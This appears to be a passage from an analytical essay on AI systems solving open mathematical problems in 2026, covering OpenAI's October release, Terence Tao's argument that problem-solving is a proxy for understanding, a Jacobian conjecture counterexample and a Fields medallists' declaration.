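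Some of these results were difficult. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of that region. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math*.

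The table sets the release beside FrontierMath Erdős, using Tao's blanks.

| | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 68 | About 4,000 |
| Full solutions | 2 | About 234 |
| Success rate | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Cost | Up to $300 per attempt | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| Human guidance | None | One prompt to one agent, for most results |
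| Lean proofs | All solutions | 42% of results |
| Source | Adamczewski and Bloom | Leech and colleagues; Dent |

The release deals with unreported failures much better than the one in August, because OpenAI gave the number of problems tried, which lets anyone work out a success rate. With 372 results from 4,000 problems, the rate is 9.3%, but this is too generous because only 63% of the results are full solutions, while another 27% settle special cases. Counting only full solutions, the rate is about 234 in 4,000, or 5.9%.

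With so many problems, this figure depends much less on chance than on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall 9.3% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the difference doesn't show that the model got worse. Bloom deliberately picked very hard problems, and Astra had to write every proof in Lean, so 5.9% doesn't show that the internal model is twice as good as Astra either.

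OpenAI disclosed less about its costs. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That figure covers only the successes, and the model tried about 17 problems for every full solution. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution took about 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000. The total may well be higher, because failures often run longer. On FrontierMath Erdős, all of Astra's failures used up their budget, while its two successes stopped early. The zeta result is a separate case because OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure.

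Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That leaves little room for human guidance, unless the prompt itself contains a good idea. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so readers have to rely on the company's account for the other 362.

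The release does the least to address contamination. If a problem is really open, the model can't have copied a complete solution, and nobody can suppose that the literature already contained an unnoticed proof of a zero-free strip for the zeta function. But Tao worries about how much of a proof comes from existing work. A proof may combine known results in a way that specialists would find routine, or it may contain a new idea, and only someone who knows the area can tell. Checking 722 papers for this will take a long time.

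Outsiders can't rerun the experiment either, because OpenAI had not released the model. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but kept testing, which it argued was necessary for developing better tools. The release is good evidence that one company's model can solve hundreds of open problems, but it can't show whether other models could have solved them.

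### Tao's forecast about unassisted research

In 2024, Tao forecast that AI was very unlikely to do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years, but he left several of his own blanks unfilled, most importantly what counts as research.

If doing research means settling an open problem that somebody else has posed, Tao's forecast had failed by September 2026, less than two years after he made it. Astra worked without human guidance on FrontierMath Erdős, and Epoch published the conditions, so the usual doubts about hidden help don't apply. Settling Erdős's problem from 1931 would count as research if a mathematician had done it. Tao had expected that mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with AI, but one prompt was enough for most of OpenAI's October results.

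His forecast could still be right if research includes deciding what to work on. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems, mathematicians contributed the First Proof problems, and OpenAI gave its model the 4,000. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this limit and quote Daniel Litt, who finds that in his own work "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" is often much harder than proving them. These tests partly measure that skill, because a model that writes a 199-page proof has to find its own lemmas. But that model was still working towards a theorem that people had wanted for over a century. To test the broader forecast fairly, somebody would have to let a model choose its own questions and then ask mathematicians whether the answers were worth having.

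## Tao's argument that solving problems is only a proxy

Whether mathematicians want an answer depends on what they want it for, a question Tao took up in his ICM essay. He asked readers to assume, whether or not they believed or liked it, that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks. He then argued that solving problems is a proxy, something people measure because it usually goes along with what they care about.

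### Why the proxy worked

Tao lists goals of research besides solving problems, such as building theories, understanding the world and training students. In the past, progress on one goal usually meant progress on the rest. Mathematicians often had to invent a technique to solve a hard problem. Others then adopted it, taught it to students and wrote textbooks about it, and sometimes it proved useful in another field. Solving problems was therefore a fair proxy for progress on the other goals.

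Solving problems was a good proxy because proofs were hard to get. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) calls this the era of "proof scarcity" and argues that it is ending. Proofs suit machine learning unusually well because computers can check them, they require no experiments, and much of the literature is digital. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Tao had planned his lecture for May under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but when he posted the slides he explained that recent events had changed it significantly.

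A person who solves a hard problem has usually understood something new, but AI can produce a proof before anyone has understood anything new. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and gives two reasons why AI is likely to make this happen. The technical reason is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, and the commercial reason is that the industry rewards achievements that are easy to quote. The commercial reason seems stronger here, because a model can't get a bad proof past Lean by making it look good. For computer-checked proofs, the technical reason applies mainly to what Lean doesn't check, such as the quality of the explanation.

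By October Tao was calling further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone "actively harmful". This is a stronger claim than saying the proxy has become inaccurate, because an inaccurate proxy doesn't by itself change what it measures. For there to be harm, a quick AI solution must also prevent some of the good that slow human work on the problem would have done.

### From solving problems to absorbing the solutions

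In the essay, Tao works out what mathematicians want from problem-solving by starting with a simple goal and repairing it each time it fails. The simple goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. It failed long before AI, because it rewards wrong solutions, and mathematicians with public email addresses have always received supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. (A real one came three months after the essay, when Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's internal models, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).)

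Tao adds that somebody must verify the solutions. Lean makes this much easier, but it only confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement matches what mathematicians meant. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's results. Three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. They considered this normal for mathematics at this level.

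A proof can be verified even if nobody understands it, including the person who prompted the model. Tao reports that the Erdős problems site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has vouched for, and that some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to. He therefore adds that mathematicians must be able to follow the solution. AI models tend to explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Tao expects them to improve, but he also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. As an example, he gives a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in Tao's own frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

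Next, other mathematicians must digest the result and use it in their own work. The final version of the goal adds that the result should enter the definitive theory of its field. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teach it from textbooks. Tao considers this slowest stage the most valuable, and the one AI can do least to speed up. He expects proofs to pile up before each stage. As a rule of thumb, he says authors shouldn't publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

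Tao is right that human acceptance can only come from people. But finding a better proof or a more general statement is a mathematical task, and he gives little reason to think AI will stay bad at it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how much can remain to be understood after a problem is solved. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed locally, because two points close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that the map can then be reversed everywhere.

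Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the casual post on X in which Alpöge announced that this was wrong. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives it in full. In slightly changed notation, it sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- (1 + xy)<sup>3</sup>z + y<sup>2</sup>(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
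- y + 3x(1 + xy)<sup>2</sup>z + 3xy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x<sup>2</sup>y − x<sup>3</sup>z

The counterexample is quick to check. The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed this with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They date their entry 20 July, the day of the announcement.

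None of this explains why such a map exists. For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map's three polynomials have at most 360 between them, which is far too few. Tao called the map "a massive miracle" when presented in this way, and thought nobody was likely to find it by brute force.

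Somebody soon posted a geometric explanation, and the day after the announcement Tao wrote his own version on his blog, What's new, trying to rely on as few unexplained coincidences as possible. He starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) arises in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one, so the product doesn't determine which linear and quadratic polynomials were multiplied. But if the two polynomials have no root in common, a small change to them moves the roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial. Multiplication, suitably normalised, can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, which is the property a counterexample needs.

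The remaining difficulty is that the two polynomials, at + b and ct<sup>2</sup> + dt + e, have five coefficients between them, while the counterexample has to be in ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao therefore imposes two conditions. The first, ad + bc = 1, fixes a coefficient of the product, and the second, a<sup>2</sup>e − abd + b<sup>2</sup>c = 1, rules out a common root. The result is a three-dimensional shape that polynomial formulas can translate into ordinary space and back, although such a shape would normally be curved in some complicated way. The case a = 0 is important here. The conditions then become bc = 1 and b<sup>2</sup>c = 1, which have the single solution b = c = 1, where one might have expected as many as six. Tao can verify all this by algebra, but he writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

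The counterexample settled the question, and the later work supplied an explanation that other mathematicians can reuse. This fits Tao's argument well, except that most of the understanding came within about a day. Tao discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm some of the calculations, so AI can evidently speed up understanding too.

It probably helped that the whole counterexample fits on three lines. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes a harder case from OpenAI's October release, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help, and its central construction "alien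 craziness". When she asked GPT-6 Astra for one of the key claims, it had to piece the answer together from across the paper.

### The declaration of September 2026

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against the way AI companies were using mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, introduced it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The other signatories include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. They drafted it within about a week, and Tao regretted that they had no time to consult more widely.

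The signatories object to companies' push to solve mathematical problems "as a benchmark", which they believe harms mathematics and mathematicians. Like Tao, they call problem-solving a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". They write that famous problems have served as landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground".

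The signatories say only that such damage could happen. The declaration contains no evidence that it already has, and they don't say what companies should do differently. They don't reject AI, which they think could speed up real mathematical understanding. Tao has his own plan for this, "Math 2.0", in which AI tools would support the mathematical community and its understanding of the subject. He is fairly optimistic about it. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, a report on a talk he gave at Harvard in November, quotes him calling the future "quite bright".

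### How to score an insight

Six days before the declaration, Tao (2026) suggested on Mastodon that AI companies hold a different competition, to be the first to announce "a new mathematical insight". He made the proposal in a single sentence, without defining an insight or naming a judge. The companies would also still be racing to be first, though in his ICM essay Tao asks mathematicians to care less about that.

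Some mathematicians think that AI already has insights. Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, wrote that the systems he had worked with were producing "beautiful new ideas". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer gave a more specific example. OpenAI's model had used his favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Although the trick was Sauer's, seeing where else it would work is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight.

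Expert referees could judge such claims blind, as in First Proof. They would probably agree less often than they do about whether a proof is correct, because people can reasonably differ about whether a derivation amounts to an explanation. For example, Tao's reconstruction of the Jacobian counterexample arrives at essentially the same map, coefficients included. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables occur in the map but call the coefficients "still an open problem", though they may not have seen Tao's post.

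Researchers could also test whether an idea is useful by teaching the idea behind an AI proof to one group of mathematicians and seeing whether they then solve more related problems than a similar group who had not learned it. This is close to a standard Tao quotes from the mathematician William Thurston, who judged work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly". But the test would be slow and expensive, and it would measure insight by counting solved problems, the proxy Tao wants to get away from. If companies trained their models to do well on it, Goodhart's law would apply again.

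### Replies to Tao and the declaration

Aaronson considers it "totally untenable" to ask people not to solve open problems with AI. He argues that nobody has shown that holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that anyone may try to solve mathematical problems, including a company people dislike. A ban would also be unenforceable once anyone with a subscription can use such models. He was writing partly about a statement by another group, the Association for Human Mathematics. The medallists don't ask for a ban, but his question about the public interest still applies to them.

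He also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. If mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results, he expects they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. But he allows that people might be happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. Tao's argument is most vulnerable here. No AI model can understand mathematics on people's behalf, which matters if human understanding is the purpose of mathematics. But if the value of mathematics lies mainly in its applications, human understanding is a means to an end and may become less necessary. Tao replies in part that AI depends on the theories people have built, because it is trained on them. This explains how AI became good at mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI will need new human theories.

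OpenAI has partly accepted the distinction between a solution and understanding. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which it published on 26 October with three new results, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to make sense of the results. This partly addresses the declaration's complaint about rushed announcements, but it leaves much of the slow work to the experts whose time, according to Tao, is already short.

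The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) agrees with Tao that solutions aren't the whole subject. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, another guest post on Tao's blog, he called OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" but found "tremendous ideas" in them. The papers had made very little progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Even solving all those problems, he wrote, would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. He thinks mathematicians should put their effort into what they control, such as hiring, publishing and training students.

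Counterexamples can settle a question without explaining much, but djbinder found that AI doesn't rely on them more than people do. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Jacobian conjecture therefore suits Tao's argument but isn't typical of AI's results. Most of those results are proofs, which contain reasons, even if people take a long time to find them.

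According to the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved within six months, more than in 1992–2025 combined. In his October slides, Tao stressed that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved, "even with massive computational expenditure". That can still be true of the frontier as a whole, since the supply of problems is endless, but it is less reassuring about the famous ones. He also called AI's ability "extremely jagged", astounding at some tasks and inadequate at others that are subjective, depend on the real world or offer little data. This applies within mathematics too, so a high score on problems with checkable answers may be weak evidence of ability in areas that are harder to score.

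### Testing AI without using up the problems

Controlled tests on open problems give Tao the better evidence he wants, but each success uses up an open problem. On 8 September Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that people were mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He conceded that the supply of problems is infinite, but said that a country surrounded by ocean can still run short of drinking water. Anyone can make up a question, such as asking for some absurdly distant digit of π, but most such questions lead nowhere, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn much from trying them. Good problems can therefore become scarce even while most problems remain unsolved.

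When an AI solves a problem, students and research groups lose much of their reason to spend years on it, developing techniques along the way. Anyone can still study the proof. How much mathematics loses depends on whether the proof contains comparable ideas and whether somebody extracts them.

First Proof largely avoids the conflict because its contributors have already solved the problems. This may be why it suits Tao so well as an example. But testing whether AI can solve problems that people haven't requires problems like those in FrontierMath Erdős, the kind the declaration is meant to protect.

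Still, measuring AI's ability uses up far fewer problems than companies have been solving. Testing the model on a random 400 of the 4,000 problems behind OpenAI's October release would have given its success rate to within about 2.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, and produced about 24 full solutions instead of 234. Tao can therefore support small tests run by outsiders and still object to mass releases. Choosing the test problems is harder, because AI's performance on problems that nobody would mind losing is weak evidence of how it would do on the ones that mathematicians value.
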